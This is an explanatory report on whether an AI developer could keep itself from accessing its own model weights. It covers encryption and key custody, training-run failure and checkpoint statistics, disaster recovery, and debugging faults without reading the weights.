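# Disaster recovery, debugging and hardware migration as access paths to AI model weights

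## What would it mean for a developer to have no access to its own model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's oversight. Most writing on weight security is therefore about theft.

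A government can also order a company to hand over the model weights it holds. Such an order fails if nobody at the company can produce readable weights. This is the appeal of a *no-access design*, a system in which no person or group at the developer can obtain readable weights, even in an emergency, though approved programs can still use them. As far as the public record shows, no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) uses such a design for its weights. Some services do already lock out their own operators, including Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple's devices.

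Exceptions to normal operation make it hard for a developer to have no access to its own model weights. Staff have to restore training runs that crash, examine faulty ones, and move weights when new machines replace old ones. Each of these jobs tends to create an *access path*, meaning any key, procedure, tool or authority through which someone could obtain readable weights. An order could require the developer to use a spare key as easily as the ordinary one.

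### Weights and checkpoints

During training, a developer regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the run's state from which training can resume. A checkpoint is several times larger than the weights because it also holds the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts each weight after each batch of data. Adam, the usual choice, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the recent corrections (gradients) and one of their squares.

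*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard arithmetic for the size of a checkpoint. The model computes with a 16-bit copy of each weight, which takes 2 bytes. The optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy, so that rounding does not erase very small updates, and stores its two averages at the same precision. These add 12 bytes, bringing the total to 14 bytes per weight, seven times the size of the working copy. For a model with a trillion weights, the working copy would take 2 terabytes and the checkpoint would take 14.

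The multiple varies. Some developers store Adam's averages at 16 bits, as *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) illustrates with DeepSeek-V3. A checkpoint saved in that form would need 10 bytes per weight. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses heavier compression to cut checkpoint size by more than half. Leaving out the optimizer state altogether can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes, according to *LLMTailor* (2026).

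Every full checkpoint contains the whole model, and in the standard format it contains the model twice. Someone who wants only to run the model can discard most of the file. The US research organisation RAND pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, so half a terabyte of the 14 terabytes would be enough. Developers also have to store checkpoints away from the training machines because, as Han and colleagues explain, a power failure across a whole rack wipes the memory of every machine in it, and only remote storage survives. Restricting access to the finished model therefore does little if staff can open a backup that holds older checkpoints.

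### How stored weights stay encrypted

The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the frontier developer Anthropic, gives the clearest public account of the arrangements for cryptographic keys. It covers running a finished model (inference) on machines whose owner the developer may not trust. The procedure uses two keys and two kinds of protected hardware. A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's owner and operating system.

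1. The developer encrypts the weight file with a random *data key*. The encrypted file can then sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. A second key, which stays inside the HSM, encrypts the data key. The developer stores the encrypted data key beside the file and deletes the readable one. The HSM never has to process terabytes of weights, only one short key.
3. When a server needs the model, it starts an approved program inside a TEE. The hardware computes a fingerprint of that program and signs it. This signed statement, the *attestation*, also carries a public key that the TEE has just generated.
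4. A key management system, the service that controls requests to the HSM, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its release policy. If they match, the HSM decrypts the data key, and the service encrypts it again with the TEE's public key and sends it over.
5. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its own protected memory.

No employee ever sees a key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone the policy authorizes can decrypt the weights without knowing the key. They describe an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, and grants themselves the right to decrypt them with a single policy edit. An administrator acting under a government order could make the same edit.

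Moving the key management system to a machine the developer owns removes the cloud account from the setup, but the developer still controls the machine. The stricter option is to run the system inside the TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. But some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the paper's workaround is to keep the TEE switched on and hold the key in its encrypted memory. A power cut would presumably destroy the key and make every file that depends on it unreadable.

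Suppliers are now trying to standardise the release policy. The company OPAQUE published an open format, the Weight Custody Manifest, that ties weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than real chips. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the intended use, in which a customer runs a provider's confidential model on the customer's own machines. The format therefore protects the developer's weights from the customer, and would protect them from the developer only if the developer could not rewrite the policy.

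### Why the weights must be readable inside the chip

A server that runs a model has to multiply the user's input by the weights, and ordinary arithmetic needs the unencrypted numbers. An encrypted messaging company, by contrast, can hold nothing it can read because its servers only pass messages along.

*Fully homomorphic encryption* is a technique for computing on encrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI inference in 2025, and the best recent figures still support that judgment. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that processing an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (word fragments) took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a prompt with 128 private tokens to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds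 on eight. Without encryption, the same step takes well under a second. Both papers used a model with 8 billion weights, at most a hundredth as many as the largest models have.

A bigger problem than speed is that Fan and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt but not the weights, which the server holds in the clear and their security goal expressly excludes. Encrypting the weights as well would make each multiplication require more computation. It would also create another key to protect, because in the usual single-key scheme anyone who could decrypt the model's answers could also decrypt the weights.

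For now, a no-access design has to rely on hardware that prevents anyone outside it from reading the weights, and on a program inside that hardware that never releases them in readable form.

### Four powers inside the word "access"

People who say that a developer "has access" to its weights may mean any of four things, and a no-access design treats them differently.

| Power | What its holder can do | Under a no-access design |
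|---|---|---|
| Copying | Take readable weights away and use them anywhere | Nobody has it |
| Running | Send inputs to the model and receive outputs | Remains, through fixed interfaces |
| Changing the software | Decide which programs touch readable weights | Remains, under tight constraints |
| Stopping | Halt a job or shut down a server | Remains |

Software changes need constraints because a developer could easily use them to copy the weights. The program inside the TEE must be able to decrypt the weights, and only its code keeps it from writing them to a disk. A developer who can add a new version to the approved list can approve one that writes the weights to a disk, and the key management system will release the data key to it as it would to any other approved version.

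A malicious version of the program can look harmless. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight at a time, which someone can call until they have them all. Another is a tool that runs the model with any loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) the user supplies and returns the result. An engineer can choose loss functions whose results reveal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the published source code and confirm that it matches the program in use. Anyone who checks can then detect a malicious program, but the developer can still install it.

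A developer without access to its model's weights could still keep full power to stop jobs, because stopping a job doesn't expose the weights. It could switch off a misbehaving model or obey an order to do so. Existing cloud tools make it hard to separate this power from others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the administrative interface that shuts a service down can typically also duplicate it or change its security policy.

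### Four arrangements that bring copying back

A *recovery key* is a spare key, or the means to rebuild one, kept so that encrypted data can still be read if the usual key is lost. Suppose a developer puts a second copy of the HSM's key on a smart card in a bank vault. If a fire destroys the HSM, the developer can still use the card to decrypt the model. But anyone who takes the card out of the vault can also decrypt every checkpoint that depends on that key.

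A *break-glass procedure* gives staff access they normally lack, usually with logging and approval. For example, if a training run starts producing nonsense at night, an engineer might get two managers' consent to inspect the run's memory for four hours. Reviewers can later check the log to see what she read, but they can't undo any copy she made.

*Signing authority* is the power to approve which software may run where the weights are readable. A release team has it if its signature alone can add a new serving program to the approved list, even if the team never handles a key that decrypts the weights.

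*Quorum custody* splits a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them, and no fewer, can rebuild or use it. With five officers and a threshold of three, the key survives the loss of two shares, and two dishonest officers cannot rebuild or use it. If the threshold is two, the secret key can be the point where a line crosses the vertical axis, with each officer holding a different point on the line. Any two of the officers' points determine the line and therefore the key, but one alone fits every possible key. Quorum custody protects well against a rogue employee but much less against an order to the company, because the company can instruct three officers just as it can instruct one. A quorum that can rebuild the key can obtain readable weights, and the definition of a no-access design rules out such a group.

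### How far existing security guidance goes

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. The lowest two cover amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Level 3 adds insiders and organised criminals, level 4 adds most operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

At level 3, even authorized staff can read the weights directly only in a sealed room on an isolated network, and RAND would allow at most 50 people into that room. Up to 20 people could still copy the weights, with approval from several colleagues, including a senior executive. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the group with access shrank to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

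Level 4 adds TEEs, each of which generates an encryption key that it never releases and runs only audited, signed code. RAND also recommends waiting at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that handles the weights, so that colleagues have time to object. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts the signed-code rule.

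RAND's Level 5 comes closest to a no-access design. RAND proposes specialised devices, similar to HSMs, that hold the weights themselves and support inference and limited fine-tuning but cannot output the weights. It pairs them with an "irrecoverable key policy", under which data are lost forever if their key is lost, and nobody can appeal for an exception. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. It left open whether one device should be able to copy its weights to another and whether initial training could happen inside the devices. If it could not, training would take place on an isolated network.

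RAND designed these levels against theft, but its list of attacks includes access that a company's own executives approve, often covertly. Its example is Carnivore, an FBI wiretap tool that operated under court authorization. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention that a developer of dangerous models may want to keep the weights from itself, starting with the first stage of training. Their paper doesn't cover backups or how to design such training, but it warns that insecure backups may defeat the whole effort.

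The advice to restrict access to model weights is in some tension with the advice to back them up. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a newer RAND guide by Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026), advises developers on each stage of an AI system's life. Its table of controls for model weights includes both encrypting them with access for authorized personnel only and backing them up regularly in secure locations. A developer can follow both instructions and still have to decide who, if anyone, can open the backup.

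The sceptical view of no-access designs is that every operational need, whether recovery, debugging or migration, ends up restoring somebody's power to copy the weights. This can be tested one need at a time. For recovery, the claim is false if an approved training program can reopen a checkpoint on replacement machines without anyone holding a key or being free to approve a different program that would export the weights. If the only dependable backup is one that the developer's staff can read, the claim holds.

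## Who needs the key when a training run fails or a site is lost?

A broken chip or cable stops a large training run every few days or hours. The run then restarts from its latest checkpoint, usually in the same building. A fire, a mass deletion or the loss of an encryption key is much rarer and may never happen to a given developer, but it can leave no usable copy of a model. Recovering from either kind of failure requires decrypting a checkpoint. Restarts happen too often for a person to approve each one. After a disaster there is time for approval, but the key may have been lost along with the data.

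### How often large runs restart

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) publishes detailed figures from a cluster of 504 GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI training. Lablup is a Korean company that helped operate the cluster. In late 2025 the cluster trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. The run used 60 machines with eight GPUs each and kept three more as spares.

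In 55 days of records, Lablup counted 523 checkpoints and 23 training sessions that ended abnormally. The sessions totaled 1,294 hours of training, with a failure every 56.2 hours on average. The average failure erased 0.98 hours of work, everything since the last checkpoint. The restarted session then spent an average of 33 minutes loading its checkpoint and training data.

Larger clusters fail more often because the machines work in lockstep, so one fault can stop them all. The usual reference point is Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, whose training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or once every 3.1 hours. Lablup also cites an estimate by Erben and colleagues that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes, which matches Llama 3's failure rate per GPU. Solar Open's run failed almost twice as often for its size as Llama 3's, so 30 minutes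 may be optimistic for a cluster of new chips.

### How often to save a checkpoint

A run that saves too rarely loses a lot of work at each failure, and one that saves too often spends its time saving. Suppose that each save pauses training for a time δ, that the run saves once every T, and that it fails once every M on average. Saving then takes up a share δ/T of the run. A failure falls, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The total share of time lost is

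δ/T + T/(2M).

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives T = √(2δM). Engineers know it as the Young/Daly formula.

Lablup estimated that each save paused training for 18 seconds during the main phase. With 56.2 hours between failures, the formula gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 133.5 minutes and lost about 2.2% of its time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. In the last phase it saved every 81.5 minutes and lost 1.82%, close to the minimum of 1.72%. The formula assumes that failures occur at random. Lablup found that they were not quite random, partly because operators often stopped a session just after a save, and it treats the result as a reference point.

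A training program can save checkpoints frequently without using the private key needed to recover them. It can encrypt each checkpoint with a fresh data key, then encrypt that data key with a *public key*, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it. The matching private key stays in an HSM. The program should also sign each checkpoint so that nobody can substitute a forged one. Only a restart requires decryption, and waiting for the key adds the same delay however recent the checkpoint is, so it doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints.

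### What a wait for the key would cost

The *key-release delay* is the time between a request to decrypt a checkpoint and the release of the key. If a run trains for M hours between failures and then waits d hours for the key, the machines are idle for d of every M + d hours, so the share of time lost is d/(M + d).

| Run | Time between failures | 1-minute delay | 30-minute delay | 8-hour delay |
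|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open, 504-GPU cluster | 56.2 hours | 0.03% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | 0.5% | 14% | 72% |
| Estimate for 100,000 GPUs | 0.5 hours | 3% | 50% | 94% |

Eight hours is a reasonable guess for human approval if failures at night have to wait until morning. On the smallest of these clusters it would cost more than five times as much as the team's choice of checkpoint interval did. At Llama 3's rate, even half an hour is expensive. (Some sources put Llama 3's interval at 2.78 hours, which seems to include planned stops and would raise the 14% to 15%.)

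*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of how little idle time a well-run developer accepts. It describes ByteRobust, the system that the Chinese technology company ByteDance uses to detect faults and restart training runs. In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97% of the time went into productive training. A 14% loss to waiting for keys would be more than four times what that job lost to faults, diagnosis and restarts combined.

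People also take an unpredictable amount of time to respond. When Lablup's operators restarted sessions by hand, the median gap was two minutes, but the longest was more than seven hours. Automatic restarts nearly always came after 10 or 11 minutes, because the operators had set a ten-minute wait. Median total downtime was 1.9 hours in the four cases where an automatic restart worked and 3.3 hours in the 17 manual cases. The longest manual case lasted 53 hours. Four cases are too few to show how much time automation saves, but Lablup traces the longest manual delays to failures at night and on weekends, and a human approver would cause the same delays.

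A staff rota could cut the wait for approval to a few minutes. At Llama 3's failure rate, the person on duty would receive about eight requests a day, or 48 if the run failed every half hour. Almost all of them would be legitimate and look the same, so the approver would probably soon stop checking them. The developer would still face delays but gain little security.

### How a restart can get its key without a person

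Routine restarts therefore need automatic key release. The procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for finished models would also work here. The key management system checks the replacement machine's attestation and sends the data key to that machine's TEE. The training program then loads the checkpoint there and resumes, without anyone seeing the key or the weights.

The checks should take well under a second per machine, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 machines. If an HSM took 10 milliseconds for each, serving them all one after another would take about two minutes. A developer could avoid this delay by having the machines that survived the failure check each new machine's attestation and pass on the key themselves. The surviving machines still hold the key in protected memory, as long as the restart leaves their TEEs running.

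The weak point is the list of approved programs, because training code keeps changing. ByteDance's engineers restarted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months to change code or data, and every code change alters the code's fingerprint. Someone therefore needs signing authority throughout the run and could misuse it.

A slow, public approval process may be less disruptive than it sounds. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance already holds non-urgent code changes until the next failure, or for 24 hours by default if none occurs. RAND recommends a 24-hour wait for changes to code that handles weights, which would delay these non-urgent changes by about a day at most. The wait would be a bigger problem for urgent bug fixes, for which ByteDance stops the run immediately.

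Automatic release can also fail. After the operators of the Korean cluster replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the software licences for the GPUs, and the new machines could not join the run. The system kept retrying and failing for hours. Lablup fixed this by moving to licences that aren't tied to a particular machine. A key-release policy that lists individual machines could fail in the same way, so it should list approved types of hardware instead. Otherwise an engineer with a stalled run will want a manual override, which is a break-glass procedure if it gives the engineer the key.

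A restart also cannot fix faulty software. Eight of the 12 automatic retry sequences Lablup recorded ended in failure, and one failed 30 times in a row. Someone then has to find the fault, and may want to look at the weights to do so. Automatic key release neither meets nor increases this need for debugging access.

### Where the copies sit and which keys they need

If a training run failed every half hour and each reload took 33 minutes, loading would take up more than half of the run, even if the key arrived immediately. Developers of very large models therefore keep copies closer to the GPUs than remote storage.

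ByteRobust keeps checkpoints in the ordinary memory and on the solid-state disks of the training machines. Each machine stores its own part of the model and sends a second copy to a partner machine while the network is idle during each training step. Wan and colleagues report that this lets a run save a checkpoint after every step with an overhead below 0.9%. When ByteRobust can't tell which machine in a group is faulty, it removes the whole group, so it picks partners from different groups to avoid removing both copies at once.

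Only remote storage survives the loss of the building, but it is slower. Wan and colleagues note that systems that rely on it typically save only every 30 minutes or every 100 steps, and that restarts at 10,000-GPU scale often take more than ten minutes.

A key has to last as long as the copy it opens, so these places need different keys.

| Where the copy is | What it survives | Key it needs |
|---|---|---|
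| Memory of a neighbouring machine | Failure of one machine | A temporary key, held only in the run's TEEs |
| Local disk | A reboot or power cut | A key that another machine or an HSM can supply again |
| Remote storage | Loss of the whole site | A long-lived key, held at more than one site |

A power cut wipes a copy held in memory, so losing its key at the same time does no further harm, and nobody needs a spare key. By the same reasoning, most restarts at a developer like ByteDance could use temporary keys. The long-lived key to the remote copies would be the one an outsider most wants, and the developer would seldom have to use it.

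In a no-access design, the training program also has to encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves protected memory. Lablup traced a checkpoint's path from the GPUs to a buffer in each machine's ordinary memory, then over the network to storage. If the storage system encrypts the checkpoint, the buffer still holds readable weights, which an administrator of the machine could copy.

Checkpoints were the main reason the cluster's storage grew from 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days. At about 1.3 terabytes each, nearly 400 new checkpoints would fit in the added space. If one key decrypted them all, anyone who obtained it could read hundreds of versions of the model. Giving each checkpoint its own key limits what one key can expose. It also makes old checkpoints easier to delete, because destroying a key makes every remaining copy of its checkpoint unreadable.

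### When a site burns down

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at the South Korean government's main data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It destroyed 96 computer systems and knocked out hundreds more. One of the 96 was G-Drive, an online drive where 125,000 officials kept their work files, and all 858 terabytes on it were lost. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* quotes an official explaining that G-Drive was large, low-performance storage and, unlike the other systems, had no backup.

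The other 95 systems did have backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, but recovery was still slow. By 2 October the government had restored only 110 of the 647 systems then thought to be affected. Restoring all of them, by then counted as 709, took 95 days, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. One likely reason is that few systems had a standby server ready to take over. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* reports that only 28 of the 647 had one, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, so the government had most of its data but often no machine to run it on. The government now wants its most important systems to recover from a disaster within an hour, according to 최 (2026), in *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*.

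An AI developer has less excuse than G-Drive's operators for not keeping a backup. A 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is less than 2% of the size of G-Drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send it to another city in about 19 minutes. The full history of a run can take far more space, and the store for Solar Open's checkpoints was larger than G-Drive. But a developer can keep the history at one site and copy only the latest few checkpoints to another.

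An encrypted backup is useless if the only hardware security module (HSM) that can decrypt it was destroyed in a fire. The developer needs a second HSM at another site, holding the same key. Commercial HSMs can copy keys to one another in encrypted form, so nobody has to see the key. The second site also needs machines that the key-release policy already accepts. If the policy covers only the hardware at the first site, someone with the authority to change it will have to do so in a hurry after the fire.

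Disasters do allow time for a careful decision, so the argument against human approval of routine restarts doesn't apply to them. If a developer loses a site once in ten years and needs a week to approve a new one, the delay takes up 0.2% of its time. It could spend that week having outsiders inspect the new site and the programs that will run there. But the people involved only need to approve a place and a program, which they can do without the key.

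### When someone deletes the backup

Anyone who controls the storage can delete encrypted files without a key. A mistaken script or an intruder could wipe both sites in minutes. The usual defence is storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period, such as 30 days, even by administrators. This protects the backup without letting anyone read it. The HSM needs a similar delay before its key can be deleted, because losing the key would make every checkpoint that depends on it unreadable at once.

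RAND's 2026 guide recommends regularly checking stored weights with hashes and digital signatures. Staff can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, from the encrypted version, so a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed but not that it can still be decrypted. The guide also lists theft among the threats that backups reduce, although a backup is one more copy to steal.

The developer has to practise recovery to find out whether it works. Every month or so, an approved program at the second site could open the latest backup, train for a few steps and compare the model's errors with the log of the original run. Staff would see only whether the results agree. The test would also reveal an expired certificate or an outdated list of approved hardware before a real disaster.

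### When the key itself goes missing

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body of academic cryptographers, voided an online election because one of the election's three trustees had irretrievably lost a private key. According to heise online's *WTF*, the voting had taken a month and was meant to fill seven posts. The election used Helios, a system that keeps votes encrypted. Each trustee held part of the key, and Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could secretly read votes or fix the outcome. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's statement that it was "technically impossible" to obtain the result. The IACR held the election again with a system in which any two of three trustees could decrypt.

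The IACR had used quorum custody with the highest possible threshold, so every share was needed. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share, independently of the others. With *n* shares and a threshold of *k*, the key is lost once n − k + 1 shares are lost. If there are three shares and all are needed, the chance of losing the key is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, almost three times as high as if one person had held the whole key. If any two of the three are enough, the key is lost only if at least two holders lose their shares, and the chance is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.7%.

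| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Holders a government must compel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 3 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 5 |

The threshold is also the number of holders whom a government would have to compel. The IACR's change made the key much safer from accidents, but it also let two trustees use the key without the third. A developer can reduce both risks by adding holders. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5, for example, raises the number of shares that can be lost from one to two, and the number of holders needed to use the key from two to three. The extra holders add little protection against a government order if all of the holders work for the same company.

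Regular checks also help. If the 5% risk is spread over a year and the holders prove each month that they still have their shares, the developer can replace a missing share before a second is lost. The yearly risk for 2-of-3 falls from 0.7% to about 0.07%. For 3-of-3 it stays at 14%, because losing one share is enough to lose the key.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that shares are lost independently. If all five holders keep their shares on the same model of smart card, one defect could destroy all five. A 1% chance of such a shared failure would put the total risk at about 1%, however many holders there were. Holders should therefore use different devices in different places.

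A quorum of people who can rebuild the key is an access path, however well it works. The alternative is to keep the key in several HSMs and give no person a share. Any one HSM could open the backups, so with three of them, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of losing the key is 0.05³, or about 0.01%, which is lower than for 3-of-5 custody. People need a threshold because a single holder of the whole key could misuse it. An HSM behind a fixed release policy gives the key only to approved programs, so the developer can make complete copies of the key without the same risk of misuse.

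HSMs can also all fail at once. A bad software update might disable them, or a mistake in the release policy might make them reject every program. Running copies of the model offer some protection, because the weights are still readable inside the TEEs during training and while the finished model serves users. An approved program can encrypt them again under a new key and save them. The developer loses the model only if the old key and every running copy disappear before anyone notices. Servers that run the finished model don't hold the optimizer state, so they could save the model but not a training run in progress.

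The developer has to build this rescue function in advance. If it encrypts the weights under any key it receives, a thief or a government could supply their own key and decrypt the weights. It should accept new keys only from HSMs whose own attestation shows that they follow the same release policy.

### Retraining as a substitute for a spare key

A developer could also keep no recovery key and retrain the model if the weights were lost. Whether this makes sense depends on what the training cost.

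Llama 3's 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs come to about 21 million GPU-hours. Developers rarely publish what they pay, but at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, repeating the run would cost about $42 million. The table below multiplies this cost, and that of a hypothetical $1 billion run, by the chance of losing the key.

| How the developer keeps the key | Chance of loss | Expected loss, $42 million run | Expected loss, $1 billion run |
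|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 custody | 14% | $6 million | $143 million |
| 2-of-3 custody | 0.7% | $300,000 | $7 million |
| 3-of-5 custody | 0.12% | $50,000 | $1.2 million |
| Three HSMs, no human holders | 0.01% | $5,000 | $125,000 |
| Any of these, with a 1% shared failure | At least 1% | At least $420,000 | At least $10 million |

On these assumptions, the risk of independent accidents doesn't justify giving people a spare key, because three HSMs are safer than any of the human quorums in this table. A 5-of-9 quorum would be safer than three HSMs, but not four. The risk of all the HSMs failing together is a better reason. A developer with a billion-dollar model might decide that an expected loss of $10 million is too high to go without an access path. Or it might decide that the money would be better spent on making such a failure less likely, for example by using HSMs from two manufacturers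 and practising recovery every month.

A second training run would probably cost less than the first. The developer already knows which settings work, and newer chips and methods may be cheaper. A developer that loses the key halfway through a run loses only half a run's work. ByteDance trains its models in up to five stages, and a developer that protected each stage with its own key could lose the last key and still restart from the previous stage.

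Besides the expense, a second run would occupy a very large cluster for weeks or months, during which customers might have no model to use and competitors would move ahead. Small differences in the order of calculations add up over a long run, so the new model would differ somewhat from the original, and the developer would have to repeat its safety tests. Even a close match requires good records, because engineers change the code throughout training. ByteRobust stores every such change in a database, which Wan and colleagues say makes the changes traceable and reproducible.

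The training data, code and records would have to survive the disaster, probably in backups that staff can read. Anyone who obtained them could train a similar model, but making another Llama 3 would take 21 million GPU-hours, while someone with a recovery key could have the original in the time it takes to copy the file.

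## Can a failing training run be debugged without reading its weights?

When a restart doesn't fix a training run, an engineer has to find the fault on machines that hold the weights in readable form. ByteDance's records suggest that engineers can find most faults without seeing the weights. Repairs are harder to allow in a system that denies engineers access to the weights, because they often change the training program itself.

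### What an engineer has to see

| Evidence | Typical fault it exposes | Risk to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Machine health, such as temperature and network errors | An overheating GPU or a dead network card | None |
| Logs and stack traces | A crash, or a machine that has stopped responding | Low, if the program never logs values from memory |
| Summary statistics, such as the loss and the gradient norm | Training that has become unstable | Low, if the list of statistics is short and fixed |
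| The actual numbers in memory | A calculation that goes wrong only for particular values | Anyone who sees them all has the model |

A *stack trace* lists the functions a program was running. If one machine in a thousand has stopped in a function that sends data to its neighbour, the trace gives an engineer a good idea of where to look. It contains only function names and line numbers, so it reveals no weights. The tool that collects the trace can be more dangerous. ByteRobust uses py-spy, an open-source program that reads another program's memory and can print variables as well as function names. In a no-access design, such a tool would have to run inside the TEE and release only the function names.

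The *loss* is the model's average error on the latest batch of training data, and the *gradient norm* is the overall size of the correction that follows from it. Each is one number per training step. ByteRobust treats a fivefold jump in either as a sign of trouble. Wan and colleagues also report that after changing the code, engineers sometimes go back a few steps, train through them again, and check that the loss matches the old record to the last bit. A match is strong evidence that the new code does the same arithmetic, and nobody has to compare the weights.

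### What ByteDance's incidents required

Wan and colleagues counted the incidents in 778,135 training jobs that ByteDance ran over three months. At most 7% of the jobs had an incident, presumably because most were small or short.

| Type of incident | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failures with a clear error message or exit code | 39,687 | 71.7% |
| Job hangs without an error message | 5,506 | 9.9% |
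| Training slows down | 442 | 0.8% |
| NaN values | 148 | 0.3% |
| Manual restart to change code or data | 9,582 | 17.3% |

*NaN*, short for "not a number", is what a computer records when a calculation has no valid result, such as zero divided by zero. Any later calculation that uses a NaN also gives a NaN, so a single one can ruin a model within a few steps. NaNs are the symptom most likely to make an engineer want to look at the numbers in memory, but they account for only 0.3% of the incidents. The true share of numerical problems is somewhat higher, because cases where engineers change the code to deal with sudden jumps in the loss count as manual restarts.

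A clear error message doesn't always reveal the cause. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 62 cases in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Faulty hardware or other infrastructure caused 21 of them. Mistakes in the engineers' code caused the other 41, so replacing machines would not have fixed them.

The study also breaks down the incidents that ByteRobust resolved in two training jobs, each on 9,600 GPUs. One ran for three months and trained a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The other ran for a month and trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

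| How ByteRobust resolved the incident | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a faulty machine and restarted | 128 (73.1%) | 71 (56.8%) |
| Compared stack traces, then removed a group of machines | 15 (8.6%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Went back to an earlier version of the code | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |
| Installed a change to the code or data | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |

None of these methods requires a person to read the weights. ByteRobust, for example, collects stack traces from every machine and sorts them into groups. Healthy machines are usually all running the same function, so the machines that differ indicate where the fault is likely to be. ByteRobust then removes the whole group those machines belong to.

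In one case it removed six machines and training resumed on spares. Engineers then tested the six for several days and found that two had defective GPU cores. This order suits a no-access design because a machine that has left the run no longer needs the weights, so engineers can wipe it and then use any debugging tool.

Most repairs were quick. The mean time was 93 seconds for errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, and 57 seconds for a change to code or data. Repairs for NaN values averaged 4,289 seconds (71 minutes) and took two hours at worst. These times run from locating the failure to a successful restart, so they may leave out some of the time spent searching for it.

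The breakdown covers only resolved incidents, so it would leave out a case where ByteRobust failed to fix a fault and an engineer spent two days reading memory. The same paper gives broader figures for 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. ByteDance fixed 33% of failures by removing machines that real-time checks had flagged, 23% by simply trying again, 9% by returning to earlier code and 1% by replaying the job on small groups of machines. The remaining third or so could include cases where engineers read memory, though automatic tests and stack traces probably account for much of it. The paper doesn't break it down.

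### Testing machines with weights that aren't secret

When a NaN appears and the ordinary GPU and network tests find nothing, ByteRobust has every machine run a reference model with the same structure as the model being trained. Each machine loads the same preset weights and performs one training step on a fixed input. Healthy machines should all produce exactly the same result, so any machine with a different result is faulty.

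The preset weights can be random numbers with no value to a thief. A developer could therefore run this test without any key, outside the protected system, and with every debugging tool switched on.

Some faulty machines pass the test because their errors appear only with particular values or under particular loads. If retrying and reverting to earlier code also fail, ByteRobust replays the training job on small groups of machines, using a version of the model with fewer layers. Wan and colleagues give an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, in which machine 13 is faulty.

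1. ByteRobust divides the machines into six groups of four neighbours: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on. Each group trains the smaller model separately. The group with machines 12 to 15 produces errors.
2. It then forms six new groups from machines whose numbers are six apart, such as 0, 6, 12 and 18. This time the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces errors.
3. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups, so ByteRobust removes it.

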